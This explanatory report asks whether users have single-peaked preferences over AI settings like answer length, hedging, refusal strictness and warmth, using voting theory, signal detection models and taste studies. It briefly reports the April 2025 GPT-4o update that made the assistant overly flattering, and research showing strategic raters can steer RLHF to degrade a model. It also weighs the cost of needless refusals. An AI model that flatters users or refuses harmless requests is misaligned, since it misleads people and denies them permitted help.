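# Do people have a single ideal level for AI settings such as caution and verbosity?

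## What would it mean to have one ideal setting for an AI, and why does it matter?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT differ in how long their answers are, how warm they sound, how much they hedge (signal that they may be wrong or unsure), how readily they refuse potentially harmful requests, and how often they check with the user before acting. Developers, and to some extent users, can turn each of these features up or down. In this report, a *setting* is the ordered scale of levels for one such feature. Economists have studied preferences over ordered scales since the 1940s, usually for public budgets or political positions. Much of that work assumes that each person has one favorite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it, a pattern called *single-peaked* preferences. Whether people's preferences about AI behavior follow this pattern is a question of fact, and the answer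 matters a good deal to anyone who has to pick one level for many users.

### One person, five levels

Suppose Ana is choosing how long her assistant's answers should be. Level 1 is a single line, level 2 a short paragraph, level 3 half a page, level 4 a full page and level 5 several pages. She likes the short paragraph best, so level 2 is her *ideal point*, or peak. Her ranking, from best to worst, is 2, 3, 1, 4, 5. Her preference is single-peaked because, on either side of that peak, she likes levels less the further they are from it.

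Now suppose her ranking is 2, 4, 3, 1, 5. Her peak is still level 2, but she prefers a full page (level 4) to half a page (level 3), even though half a page is closer to her peak. She may find half a page too long to skim and too short to settle anything. Her liking falls at level 3 and rises again at level 4, which breaks the pattern. A preference in which some middle level ranks below a level on each side of it is *double-peaked*.

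Nakada and Yoshimura (2026) give the exact condition in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*. A person whose peak is p prefers level x to level y whenever y < x ≤ p or p ≤ x < y.

That condition applies only to levels on the same side of the peak. For a level below the peak and a level above it, either order is allowed, and Weymark (2011) points out in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* that two people with the same peak may rank such levels differently. Ana could move the single line to last place (2, 3, 4, 5, 1) and her preference would still be single-peaked. So nobody has to work out whether one line is "as far" from a short paragraph as half a page is.

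The single-peaked condition still rules out most rankings. Five levels can be ranked in 120 ways, but at most 16 of those rankings are single-peaked with respect to a given scale. This follows from the general limit of 2 to the power n − 1 for n levels, which Puppe (2016) uses in *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited*. Someone who ranked the five levels at random would fit the pattern about 13% of the time.

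The condition allows a person's ideal level to sit at the end of the scale. Somebody who wants answers "as short as possible" ranks the levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so their preference peaks at level 1 and falls steadily from there. A finding like "users always want less hedging" is therefore evidence of an ideal level at the bottom of the scale, though people tend to picture an ideal level as a moderate one and may read the finding as evidence that none exists. A dip in the middle of the scale would count against a single peak.

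People can disagree about the best level and still each have single-peaked preferences. Ana likes a short paragraph best and her colleague Carla likes several pages best, but both preferences can be single-peaked as long as they share the same order of levels, from short to long. If half the users in a survey want terse answers and the other half want essays, each user might still have only one peak.

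The condition does fail, though mildly, when a preference has a flat top. Suppose Ben likes levels 2 and 3 equally and likes other levels less the further they are from those two. Weymark calls such a preference single-plateaued, and treats a single-peaked preference as the special case in which the plateau is one level wide. Ben has an acceptable range but no ideal point, and if someone asks him for one, he may name either level. A person who does not care how warm an assistant sounds has a plateau as wide as the scale.

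### Many people, one AI

When people choose a setting only for themselves, having a single peak in their preferences mostly just makes the best level easier to find. If Ana makes the answers a little longer and likes them less, she can stop, because she would like even longer answers even less. With two peaks, she might stop too early and never find the level she likes best.

The choice of setting matters more when many people share it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the assistant too flattering. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its account of the episode, that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference." It promised users more control, including a choice of several default personalities. That helps, but someone still has to choose a level for many people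 who disagree, because some users will never change the settings and OpenAI offered control only to the extent that it is "safe and feasible."

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked preferences make this problem much easier. He imagined a committee that votes on every pair of options and looks for the one that beats all the others, now called a Condorcet winner. If every member has single-peaked preferences, the winner is the median peak, which is the middle one when the members' ideal points are ordered from lowest to highest.

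The proof can be shown with five people who share an assistant and whose ideal answer lengths are levels 1, 2, 3, 5 and 5. The median, level 3, wins a majority against any other level. Against level 4 or 5, it gets the votes of the people who peak at 1, 2 and 3, because longer answers are further from their peaks. Against level 1 or 2, it gets the votes of the people who peak at 3, 5 and 5, because shorter answers are further from theirs. The argument works for any odd number of people, because the person in the middle and everyone on one side always form a majority. With an even number, the two middle peaks can tie, and Black left that to a chairman's casting vote.

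Black expected single-peaked preferences to occur in practice. His examples include numerical quantities such as the school-leaving age, according to *Duncan Black* (Vlek, 2009), a set of lecture slides on his paper. Answer length looks like a similar quantity. Black also knew that when some preferences have two peaks, there may be no level that beats all the others.

By Black's theorem, no other level could win a majority against the median, but that doesn't mean the median makes people happiest in total. Majority voting ignores how much each person minds. The two people who want several pages may suffer more from half a page than the other three gain from it.

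### Why not take the average?

Averaging the ideal points looks just as fair and gives weight to the people at the edges, but it also lets them pull the result toward their own ideal by exaggerating.

Suppose three people must agree on the strictness of a shared assistant (how readily it refuses or limits its answer to a request that might be harmful), on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ideal points are 30, 40 and 50. If all three report honestly, the average is 40. But if the first person claims to want 0, the average falls to 30, which is that person's ideal. If the third person claims 80 while the others are honest, the average rises to 50, which is the third person's ideal. When everyone exaggerates, the person with the most room to exaggerate has the advantage. If the ideal points were 10, 20 and 30, for example, the third person could report 90 and bring the average to 30 even if the other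 two reported 0, the lowest they could go.

Under the *median rule*, each person names an ideal point and the group adopts the middle one. Honest reports of 30, 40 and 50 give 40. If the first person now claims 0, the median is still 40. That person can only move it by claiming something above 40, which pushes the outcome further from 30. Likewise, the third person can only move the median down, away from 50, and the second already has the level they want. The median rule is therefore *strategyproof*, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting. This result assumes that preferences are single-peaked, so that a person who peaks at 30 likes 45 less than 40.

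The Victorian statistician Francis Galton complained about averages on similar grounds in 1907. He wrote that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness," a line quoted in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*. According to the *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, he was thinking of juries that set damages and committees that decide on a sum of money.

Weymark credits Black with showing that the median rule is strategyproof for an odd number of people. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, later studied rules that use only people's peaks, treat all voters alike and never pick a level when everyone prefers some other one. He proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is the median rule with some fixed ballots added, fewer than there are voters. A fixed ballot is a vote that the rule's designer writes in advance. With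 two added at 100, the example above becomes 30, 40, 50, 100 and 100, and the median is 50. A developer can therefore lean toward strictness openly, without giving any user a reason to lie.

The median rule also needs little information, since people report only their ideal level and not the rest of their ranking. Nakada and Yoshimura study what a planner can safely do with so little information. Suppose three people report 30, 40 and 95. The average is 55, but the people who reported 30 and 40 both prefer 40 to 55, however they rank everything else, so the average would always lose a majority vote to the median. Nakada and Yoshimura require that the chosen level never lose such a vote to a level the rule did not choose, for any single-peaked preferences that fit the reported peaks. They also require that changes in the most extreme reports not affect the outcome. The median rule is the only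 efficient rule that meets both requirements.

### The theorem that single peaks get around

These results are surprising because, in general, no such rule exists. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, with some unattractive exceptions, any voting rule that picks one option from people's rankings without using chance lets someone gain by misreporting their ranking in some situations. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives the exceptions as rules that guarantee one fixed person their first choice and rules that allow no more than two outcomes.

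The median rule has no dictator and can have any number of outcomes, yet nobody can manipulate it when preferences are single-peaked. This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which is about rules that must work for every possible ranking. Without the restriction to single-peaked preferences, the median rule is no longer protected against manipulation.

This problem arises in AI training. Developers commonly tune a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they favor. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when some raters misreport their preferences to steer the result. For one existing method that combines feedback from several raters, they proved that a single strategic rater can, in the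 worst case, make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the rater feigns a strong preference about a feature nobody cares about, and this shifts the whole model. They also used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, with k raters, any fully strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best attainable average satisfaction.

The paper's remedy estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature of an answer, takes the median weight for each feature, and then chooses cautiously given the uncertainty in the estimates. If the model can vary each feature independently, a rater has little to gain from misreporting, and the possible gain shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons, provided they are varied enough. The method takes a median of weights, not of ideal levels, and assumes that preferences are linear, so a rater wants as much of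 a feature as possible, wants as little as possible, or doesn't care. In terms of settings, every rater with a view has a peak at one end of the scale. The paper does not test whether real people's preferences have this shape.

Research outside AI does not justify taking single-peaked preferences for granted. Puppe, who defends the assumption on theoretical grounds, calls the empirical evidence for it mixed. Some of the work he reviews finds that deliberation moves groups toward single-peakedness, but other researchers he cites doubt that it applies where compromise is hard to reach.

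### One request or all of them

"Ana likes short paragraphs best" can mean two things. It may mean that when she compares five answers to the same question, from one line to several pages, she ranks the short paragraph first. Or it may mean that she prefers short paragraphs as an *overall setting*, one level that applies to every topic and task. She would choose it once, from a menu, and get short paragraphs whether she asked about a recipe, a tax form or a bug in her code. The alternative to an overall setting is a *per-topic setting*, with a separate level for each topic or kind of task.

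A person can have an ideal answer length for each request without having a single ideal verbosity setting overall. Ana might want one line when she asks for the capital of Australia and a full page when she asks how to contest a parking fine. For each request, she likes an answer less the further its length is from her ideal. Her ranking of overall settings has to combine her preferences for all her requests, and whether that ranking has a single peak depends on how they combine.

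A person may have a best level for a given request, that level may change with the topic, and the person's preference over one overall setting may have more than one peak. These are three separate claims, and the second does not imply the third, though they are easy to confuse. They also need different evidence. A study in which people rate answers to single prompts bears on the first claim, and on the second if the prompts cover several topics. A record of where people leave a slider that governs every conversation is evidence about the overall setting.

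Black's and Moulin's theorems apply to the scale the group is deciding on. When a company picks one default for everybody, that scale is the overall setting. Even if each person has a single peak on every separate request, that does not guarantee that the median will win a majority or that people will report their ideal points honestly.

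## Why would anyone prefer a middling amount of length, hedging or caution?

The usual explanation is that more of a feature brings both benefits and drawbacks, which grow at different rates. The first few sentences of an answer tell Ana most of what she wanted to know. Later sentences tell her less, but she still has to read them, so she prefers an answer that ends when another sentence wouldn't be worth the effort of reading it.

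The psychologist Clyde Coombs spent much of his career on preferences like this. People had noticed them long before. In the eighteenth century, the chemist Joseph Priestley wrote about how pleasure and pain come and go as temperature changes. Coombs did not want to accept single-peaked preferences as a brute fact, so he tried to derive them from simpler principles of pleasure and pain. He and George Avrunin published the result in 1977. This account comes from *Clyde Hamilton Coombs* (Tversky, 1992), a memoir by his former student Amos Tversky.

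### Benefits level off and costs build up

Coombs and Avrunin summed up their principle as "Good things satiate, bad things escalate." Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2014), in *From Perception to Preference and on to Inference*, retell their example of a vacation of no fixed length. The first days bring rest and new experiences, but each further day adds a little less. The traveler also misses the comforts of home, and that feeling grows faster toward the end. As the trip gets longer, its total value therefore rises, peaks and falls. Coombs and Avrunin proved that preference has a single peak whenever a choice involves a conflict between good effects that satiate and bad effects that escalate.

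A benefit that levels off is *concave*, meaning each step adds less than the one before, while a cost that builds up is *convex*, meaning each step adds more. A straight line, where every step adds the same amount, is the borderline case between the two.

Here are some invented numbers for Ana's five answer lengths.

| Level | Benefit | Cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one line) | 12 | 2 | 10 |
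| 2 (short paragraph) | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 (half a page) | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 (full page) | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| 5 (several pages) | 24 | 38 | −14 |

Moving from level 1 to level 2 adds 6 to the benefits and 2 to the drawbacks, so Ana gains. Moving to level 3 adds 4 to the benefits and 6 to the drawbacks, so she loses. Each later step also leaves her worse off, because it adds less benefit and more drawback than the one before. Her ranking from best to worst is 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, which has a single peak at level 2.

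The argument depends on the shape of the curves. Suppose a full page settles Ana's question completely, which raises the benefit of levels 4 and 5 to 33. A full page (level 4) now scores 13, between half a page at 12 and a short paragraph at 14. Her ranking becomes 2, 4, 3, 1, 5, which has two peaks, at levels 2 and 4. The benefit no longer levels off, because the step to a full page adds 11 and the previous step added only 4. Installation instructions may well be like this, because half of the steps are of little use without the rest.

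### Why extra components weaken the case

*Single-peaked functions and the theory of preference* (1977) concludes that a single peak is inevitable if options have one component, quite likely if they have two, and "must be contrived" if they have three or more. A component is roughly one respect in which an option can be good or bad. The paper's abstract is on the page *Publications of George Avrunin*.

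With only one component, Ana's preference has a single peak at an end of the scale. She would want the longest answer if length affected only how much information she got, and the shortest if it affected only how much effort the answer took to read.

With two components, the theory also needs what Coombs and Avrunin call an elimination principle, which removes some options from consideration. *The Structure of Conflict* (Coombs and Avrunin, 1988), a book mostly about disputes between people, similarly rules out any option that would mean an unnecessary concession. For Ana, a rambling page that tells her no more than a tight half page would drop out. The remaining answers can be ordered, because any answer that tells her more than another must also take more effort, or it would have eliminated the other. A single peak is likely along that order, though the installation instructions show how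 this can fail.

Adding a third component, warmth, can produce more than one peak. A short cold answer, a medium warm one and a long cold one can all survive elimination, since none beats another on all three components. Ordering the answers by length then no longer orders them by warmth. If the half-page answer is cold and the full-page answer is warm, Ana's liking may dip at half a page and then recover. To guarantee a single peak, someone would have to choose the answers so that all three components change together.

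An AI setting already has an order, and if every benefit levels off along that order and every drawback builds up, the total has one peak however many components there are. But each extra component also has to meet this condition, so a control that changes only length is more likely to meet it than one labeled "personality," which may change a dozen things at once.

*The Structure of Conflict* similarly distinguishes simple options from complex ones. Preferences for the amount of sugar in coffee or the temperature of a shower often have one peak, but this is less common for preferences among colleges or vacation destinations, even if someone orders the options by cost.

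The choice of scale also matters. Coombs and his wife Lolagene, who studied fertility, asked people in many countries about the families they wanted. According to Tversky, an ideal number of children and an ideal balance of boys and girls described the answers better than an ideal number of boys and an ideal number of girls. Similarly, a person using AI might have an ideal total reading time for a task but no ideal length for each message.

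### The best length for an answer

For answer length, a simple formula shows where the peak falls and what moves it. Suppose the first t words of an answer are worth

B(1 − e^(−t/k))

to the reader. Here B is the value of a complete answer, and k measures how slowly that value arrives. After k words the reader has 63% of it, after 2k words 86%, and after 3k words 95%. This is a common way to model a benefit that levels off. *Many-eyes and sentinels in selfish and cooperative groups*, a study of how animals share the work of watching for predators, uses the same curve for the benefit of vigilance.

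Suppose also that each word costs the reader c in time and attention, so that the net value is B(1 − e^(−t/k)) − ct. The cost here is a straight line, but one peak still follows because the benefit bends. The next word is worth (B/k)e^(−t/k), which shrinks as the answer gets longer. The reader should want more words until that value has fallen to c, which happens at

t = k ln(B/(ck)).

With B = 10, k = 100 and c = 0.02, the best length is about 161 words. The reader gains 8 from the answer and loses 3.2 to its length, for a net value of 4.8. A 50-word answer would score 2.9 and a 300-word answer 3.5. A 500-word answer would score just below zero, slightly worse than no answer.

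For the same reader, a harder question with B = 30 and k = 300 has a best length of about 483 words.

Difficulty alone does not have this effect. If a question takes longer to explain but the answer is worth no more than before (B = 10, k = 300), the best length is about 153 words, slightly shorter than for the easy question, because each word adds so little that the reader is better off with a partial answer. If the answer is worth three times as much but is no harder to explain (B = 30, k = 100), the best length is about 271 words. For the original question, a reader in a hurry who finds each word twice as burdensome would want only 92 words.

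These numbers are invented, and we would need to measure real readers' length preferences to know whether the formula fits them. The example does suggest that a reader's ideal length may be hard to identify, because the curve is quite flat near its peak. Answers of 100 words and 240 words both score about 4.3, only a tenth below the best. A reader could easily name either length as ideal, or name one today and the other tomorrow, without any change in the underlying preference.

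### The best level of strictness

Strictness needs a different model, because the AI can err either by refusing a harmless request or by answering a harmful one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study thresholds of perception, deals with this kind of choice.

Suppose the AI gives each request a risk score and refuses when the score is above some threshold. A low threshold means a strict AI. Harmful requests tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold avoids every mistake. The user wants the threshold with the smallest total loss:

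loss = w₀ × (share of harmless requests refused) + w₁ × (share of harmful requests answered).

The weights w₀ and w₁ reflect how common each kind of request is and how much the user minds each kind of mistake.

If the threshold rises slightly, the AI starts to answer the requests that score just above the old threshold. Some are harmless, which is a gain, and some are harmful, which is a loss. The change is worth making as long as f₁/f₀ is less than w₀/w₁, where f₁ and f₀ are the densities of harmful and harmless requests at that score. If f₁/f₀ rises steadily with the score, it passes w₀/w₁ at most once. Below that point the user wants a higher threshold, and above it a lower one, so the preference has a single peak.

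If scores follow a bell curve centered at 3 for harmless requests and 7 for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio of the harmful curve to the harmless one at score s is e^(s − 5), which rises with s. The best threshold for refusing is 5 + ln(w₀/w₁), where w₀ is the weight given to wrong refusals and w₁ the weight given to missed harms. With equal weights, the threshold is 5, halfway between the centers. If missed harms weigh about 2.7 times as much as wrong refusals, it falls to 4.

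| Threshold | Harmless refused | Harmful answered | Loss, equal weights | Loss, missed harms × 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 2% | 52 | 56 |
| 4 | 31% | 7% | 38 | 49 |
| 5 | 16% | 16% | 32 | 59 |
| 6 | 7% | 31% | 38 | 90 |
| 7 | 2% | 50% | 52 | 137 |

The loss in each column falls to one low point and then rises. Two users who agree on every fact about the AI can still want different thresholds because they weigh the mistakes differently.

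How common harmful requests are can matter as much as how bad they are. If only one request in a hundred is harmful, and the user minds a missed harm ten times as much as a wrong refusal, the best threshold is about 7.3. At that level the AI refuses fewer than 2% of harmless requests and answers 56% of harmful ones. A stricter AI would serve this user worse, because harmless requests are so much more numerous that the extra wrong refusals would outweigh the harms prevented. Someone who minds a missed harm a thousand times as much as a wrong refusal would want a threshold of about 2.7.

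This model does not quite follow the principle that bad things escalate. As the threshold rises past 7, each further step lets through fewer additional harmful requests than the one before, so the harm levels off. The preference still has a single peak because the number of additional harmless requests falls even faster. A steadily rising ratio of additional harmful requests to additional harmless ones is enough to produce a single peak.

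The ratio might not rise steadily, though. People with bad intentions can reword a request until it looks innocent, and then the lowest scores may hide more harm than the middling ones. Suppose that, on one sensitive subject, an AI sorts requests into three bands:

- Low scores: 50 harmless requests and 12 harmful ones.
- Middle scores: 40 harmless and 4 harmful.
- High scores: 4 harmless and 16 harmful.

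If a missed harm counts five times as much as a wrong refusal, the total penalty is 160 for refusing nothing, 84 for refusing only the high band, 104 for refusing the middle band as well, and 94 for refusing everything. This user would most like the AI to refuse only the high band, but would rather it avoid the subject altogether than refuse the top two bands. The user's values are ordinary, but the faulty risk score gives the preference two peaks. Even with a good score for each topic, using one threshold for several topics is a further problem, because the best threshold may differ among them.

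### The best amount of hedging

Hedging works much like refusal if the AI first hedges the claims most likely to be wrong. Suppose a warning on a false claim saves the reader 9 units of trouble, and a warning on a true claim does 1 unit of harm by casting doubt on something reliable. If a claim has probability p of being wrong, a warning is worth having when 9p > 1 − p, which means p is above 10%. The reader wants the AI to hedge every claim above 10% and no others. The total benefit levels off as the AI adds warnings because the first ones go where they help most.

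A middling amount of hedging can be ideal only if the AI knows which claims are likely to be wrong. If it places warnings at random, each is worth the same on average, so the reader should want either all of them or none. If 5% of claims are wrong, the average warning does more harm than good and the ideal is no hedging, while at 20% the ideal is to hedge everything. A user who asks for no hedging may therefore be reacting sensibly to warnings that carry no information, and might want some if the AI placed them better.

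### Peaks at the end of the scale

The theory predicts that preference peaks at one end of the scale when one of the two forces is missing or too weak. Tversky gives money and pain as the standard examples, since it is natural to assume that everyone wants more money and less pain. A reader who searches a long answer for one fact and skips the rest is barely slowed by extra words and may want the longest answer available. In the length formula, a reader wants no answer at all if the burden of reading even the first word outweighs its benefit (c above B/k). A user who minds refusals and gives no weight to harm wants an AI that never refuses.

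The peak can also be at the end of the scale when both forces are present. Luan and colleagues studied a simple way to judge which of two things is larger, such as which of two cities has more people. A person checks the most reliable clue first, decides on it if the cities differ by more than some threshold, and otherwise moves to the next clue. With a higher threshold, people rely less on the best clue and more on the others. Accuracy had a single peak in all 746 simulated environments with three clues. But for 39 sets of real data, the best threshold was zero, so people would do best by relying almost entirely on the best clue. The study measured accuracy, not liking, but it shows that a real trade-off doesn't guarantee a moderate ideal.

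### Where the theory predicts nothing

If the drawbacks level off, the theory no longer implies a single peak. Suppose an AI agent stops to ask its user questions, and each question saves the user 3 minutes by preventing a mistake. The first question takes 10 minutes of the user's time because it interrupts other work, but each later one takes only 1 minute because the user is already at the keyboard. One question leaves the user 7 minutes worse off than none, while six leave the user 3 minutes better off. This user would like the agent to ask many questions or none, and likes a single question least.

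A middle level can also fail because it serves neither of two purposes. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes*, which models how people choose which opinions to voice, gives the example of someone who sees a line 1 meter long while everyone else in the room reports 3 meters. The person can be honest by saying 1 meter or fit in by saying 3 meters, but saying 2 meters achieves neither. Hedging could work the same way for a user who wants either a firm verdict to act on or a full account of the uncertainty. A few vague words such as "possibly" would make the verdict less firm without explaining the uncertainty.

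For tone, even the shape of the curves is hard to predict. Extra warmth may comfort one user more and more but irritate another from the start, and the theory doesn't predict which reaction to expect.

The theory is also easy to fit after the fact, because some combination of a concave benefit and a convex cost will produce any single-peaked ranking of a handful of levels. Ana's single peak is therefore weak evidence for the theory. A better test is to change the benefit or the cost and see whether her peak moves in the expected direction. If the theory is correct, she should want shorter answers when she is in a hurry and a stricter AI when missed harms become more serious.

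## How can one tell whether a person's preference has a single peak?

Suppose Ana's assistant has a slider with five levels for answer length, and she leaves it at level 2, a short paragraph. If she has tried all five levels, her choice shows her ideal point but not how she ranks the other four levels. There are 24 possible orders for those four, and only 4 of them would make her preference single-peaked. Records of where people leave a slider can therefore show where their peaks are, but not whether their liking falls steadily on both sides.

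A single choice between two answers reveals even less. If Ana prefers half a page to a full page, her favorite could still be any level except the full page. The choice also can't count against a single peak. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) points out that every preference is single-peaked when there are only two options. Much of the feedback that developers use to train AI models consists of choices like this.

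Comparisons become informative when the same person compares several levels for the same request. Ana needs to make only four comparisons: level 1 against 2, 2 against 3, 3 against 4, and 4 against 5. If her preference has a single peak, she picks the longer answer in each pair until she reaches her favorite level, and the shorter one after that. If she picks the shorter answer in one pair and the longer one in the next, she likes the level that appears in both pairs less than either of its neighbors.

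### The ranking test

The most direct test is to have one person rank or rate four or more levels for the same request, then check the ranking for valleys. A valley is a level that the person ranks below some level on each side of it. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey of the field, shows that a ranking has a single peak if and only if it has no valley.

Anyone can check by hand whether a ranking has a single peak. Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk, in *Single-peaked consistency and its complexity* (2008), proved that if it does, the level ranked last must lie at one end of the scale, since otherwise there would be a better level on each side of it. Once that level is crossed out, the same must hold for the levels that remain. In Ana's ranking of 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, from best to worst, she crosses out 5, 4, 1 and 3 in that order, and each is at an end when she crosses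 it out. If her ranking is 2, 4, 3, 1, 5, she crosses out 5 and then 1, which leaves levels 2, 3 and 4. The worst of these is 3, which is in the middle, so this ranking does not have a single peak.

A ranking may fail the test only because of a slip. Suppose Ana's real ranking is 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 but she accidentally swaps two neighboring places. Three of the four possible swaps still give a single-peaked ranking. The fourth puts level 5 (several pages) above level 4 (a full page), which creates a valley at level 4. Ana could easily make this mistake, because she dislikes both lengths and may not think hard about which is worse. A careful researcher would ask her again to see whether the valley comes back. Ratings help because they show how deep the valley is, and the researcher can compare that depth with how much Ana's ratings change when she rates the same answer twice.

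The researcher also has to fix the order of the levels before looking at the results, because any one person's ranking is single-peaked on some order, such as the order of the ranking itself. A whole group's rankings may also fit several orders. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found that when all the votes in an election are single-peaked on some order of the candidates, they typically fit many quite different orders, so the order an algorithm finds means little. Answers can be ordered by length in advance, which makes the test much stricter.

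A preference can have two peaks on one scale and a single peak on another. *Facility Location with Double-peaked Preferences* (Filos-Ratsikas, Li and colleagues, 2015) describes a parent who wants a primary school within a five-minute walk but not next door, because of the noise and parking trouble. This parent has two ideal locations for the school along the street, one on each side of the house, but only one ideal distance from the house.

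### How often random answers pass

A person who ranks levels at random will sometimes pass the test. With five levels, the chance that the lowest-ranked level is at an end is 2 in 5. The chance that the next-lowest is at an end of the remaining four is 2 in 4, then 2 in 3 for the one after that, and the last two levels always pass. Multiplying these chances gives the 13% mentioned earlier. Each added level doubles the number of single-peaked rankings, but the number of possible rankings grows much faster, so a random ranking passes less often. *Partial single-peakedness* (Feld and Grofman, 1986) lists the rates for three to seven options.

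| Levels | Possible rankings | Single-peaked | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 13% |
| 6 | 720 | 32 | 4% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 64 | 1% |

A menu with only low, medium and high is therefore a weak test, because people fail it only if they rank medium last. If 70 of 100 users pass, that is hardly more than the 67 expected from random answers, whereas 70 passes with five levels would be strong evidence that most people have a single peak. Repeating the three-level test on five separate topics makes it about as strict as one test with five levels, since someone who answers at random has about a 13% chance of passing either.

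A group can beat chance even if most of its members fail the test. If 40 of 100 people pass with five levels, the group clearly isn't answering at random, but the other 60 have given rankings with a valley. We would then want to know how deep the valleys are and whether they reappear when people answer again.

People have often assumed that preferences have a single peak, but have tested this far less often. In *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer wrote that he knew of no empirical studies of how often voters' preferences are single-peaked, even though the idea is important in political science.

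### A test from politics

The political scientist Patrick Egan published a test of this kind in 2014. He used national surveys, designed for the purpose, about problems with credible proposals to both the left and the right of current policy. According to Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, the issues included education, health care, illegal immigration and foreign oil. Egan found that many Americans preferred both the liberal and the conservative proposal to the moderate status quo. His explanation was that they wanted the government to "do something" and cared less about which direction it took. This differs from the usual assumption that liberals rank the liberal proposal first, the status quo second and the conservative proposal last, and that conservatives do the reverse.

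Egan also drew on surveys from 1964 to 1970 about the Vietnam War. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues report that a considerable fraction of the public ranked the middle course, keeping American troops in Vietnam while trying to end the war, below both pulling out entirely and taking a stronger stand.

With three options, a third of people answering at random would rank the middle one last, so a large number of double-peaked answers doesn't by itself show that people really have double-peaked preferences. The more convincing evidence is that double peaks were less common on issues where the public disagreed about the goal, and became more common after events that made people more worried about a problem, since random answers would not follow that pattern.

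In these surveys the middle option was also the current policy, so it is hard to tell whether people disliked moderation or were fed up with that policy. The same problem could arise with AI if the middle level is what users already have. A researcher could separate the two explanations by describing the same middle level as the current default to some users and as a new option to others.

Double peaks can also arise when people have a good alternative. *Facility Location with Public Locations and Private Doubly-Peaked Costs* (2025) gives the example of parents who want their town to spend either a lot on public schools, so their children can attend good ones, or very little, so they can save on taxes and pay for private school. Moderate spending would leave them with higher taxes and schools they don't want to use.

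### Why averages mislead

Researchers often report average ratings, which can peak at a level that is nobody's favorite. Let t be the length of an answer, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest. One user always prefers longer answers and rates each one √t. Another always prefers shorter answers and rates each one √(1 − t). Their average rating is 0.50 at either end of the scale and 0.71 in the middle. On a chart of the average, medium answers would look like the favorite, even though neither user likes them best.

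Averaging can also create a valley. If the two users' liking is t² and (1 − t)², the average is 0.50 at the ends of the scale and 0.25 in the middle. The average therefore has two peaks, although each user has only one, at their favorite end. The result differs from the square-root example because the square-root curves level off toward each user's favorite end, while the squared curves get steeper.

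*Sweet-taste liking is associated with preference for less risky and immediate rewards* (2026) provides a real example. In this study, 100 people rated sugar solutions of five strengths, and the researchers classed 28 as sweet-likers and 72 as sweet-dislikers. The last row below combines the two groups' averages, weighted by group size.

| Sugar concentration (moles per liter) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
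|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet-likers | −7.6 | −5.9 | 12.0 | 31.1 | 51.1 |
| Sweet-dislikers | 8.3 | 9.4 | 15.3 | 6.7 | −16.4 |
| Everyone | 3.8 | 5.1 | 14.4 | 13.5 | 2.5 |

The combined average peaks in the middle and is lowest for the sweetest solution, which the sweet-likers enjoyed most by a wide margin. The researchers sorted people by how they rated that solution, so part of the gap between the groups there results from the sorting. But the two groups' ratings also move in opposite directions from the third solution to the fourth, while the average barely changes.

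The average for the sweet-dislikers may hide different patterns. *Effects of Sweet-Liking on Body Composition Depend on Age and Lifestyle* (2020) describes taste tests with 148 people in the UK and 126 in the US. The researchers sorted people by the shape of their ratings and found three main groups. One liked the solutions more as they got sweeter, another liked them less, and a third liked a medium sweetness best. All three patterns are single-peaked, but they are group averages, so some individuals' ratings may have had a valley.

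Earlier researchers often overlooked the third group, people who liked medium sweetness best. *Quantifying Sweet Taste Liker Phenotypes* (2019) reports that some researchers treated these people as outliers, while others counted them as sweet-dislikers. In that study's data, they resembled sweet-likers more than sweet-dislikers.

Averaging one person's answers across topics can mislead in the same way. IVN (2015), a political news site, retells political scientist David Broockman's example of an uncle with extremely liberal economic views and extremely conservative social views. On average he looks like a moderate, though none of his views are moderate. Similarly, a user who wants very strict answers about medicine and very loose ones about fiction would appear to want medium strictness.

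### Coombs's unfolding model

Clyde Coombs devised a way to infer a scale from people's rankings. In his *unfolding model*, people and options are points on the same line, and each person prefers options closer to their own ideal point. We can picture the five answer lengths as marks on a string. If we pick up the string at Ana's ideal point and let both sides hang down together, the marks from top to bottom give her ranking. A researcher who has only the rankings tries to unfold them to recover the string.

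This model is stricter than single-peakedness because it compares distances on opposite sides of the peak. Kamiya, Orlik and colleagues (2004), in *Ranking Patterns of the Unfolding Model and Arrangements*, explain how many rankings it allows. The ranking changes only when the ideal point passes the midpoint between two levels. Five levels have ten such midpoints, so only 11 rankings are possible for a given spacing of the levels, compared with 16 single-peaked rankings.

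People can therefore fail to fit the unfolding model even if each of them has a single peak. Suppose one user ranks four levels 2, 3, 4, 1 from best to worst, and another ranks them 3, 2, 1, 4. Both rankings are single-peaked. The first user's ideal point must be right of the midpoint between levels 1 and 4 and left of the midpoint between levels 2 and 3. The second user's must be left of the 1–4 midpoint and right of the 2–3 midpoint. These conditions require the two midpoints to be in opposite orders, so no spacing of the levels fits both users.

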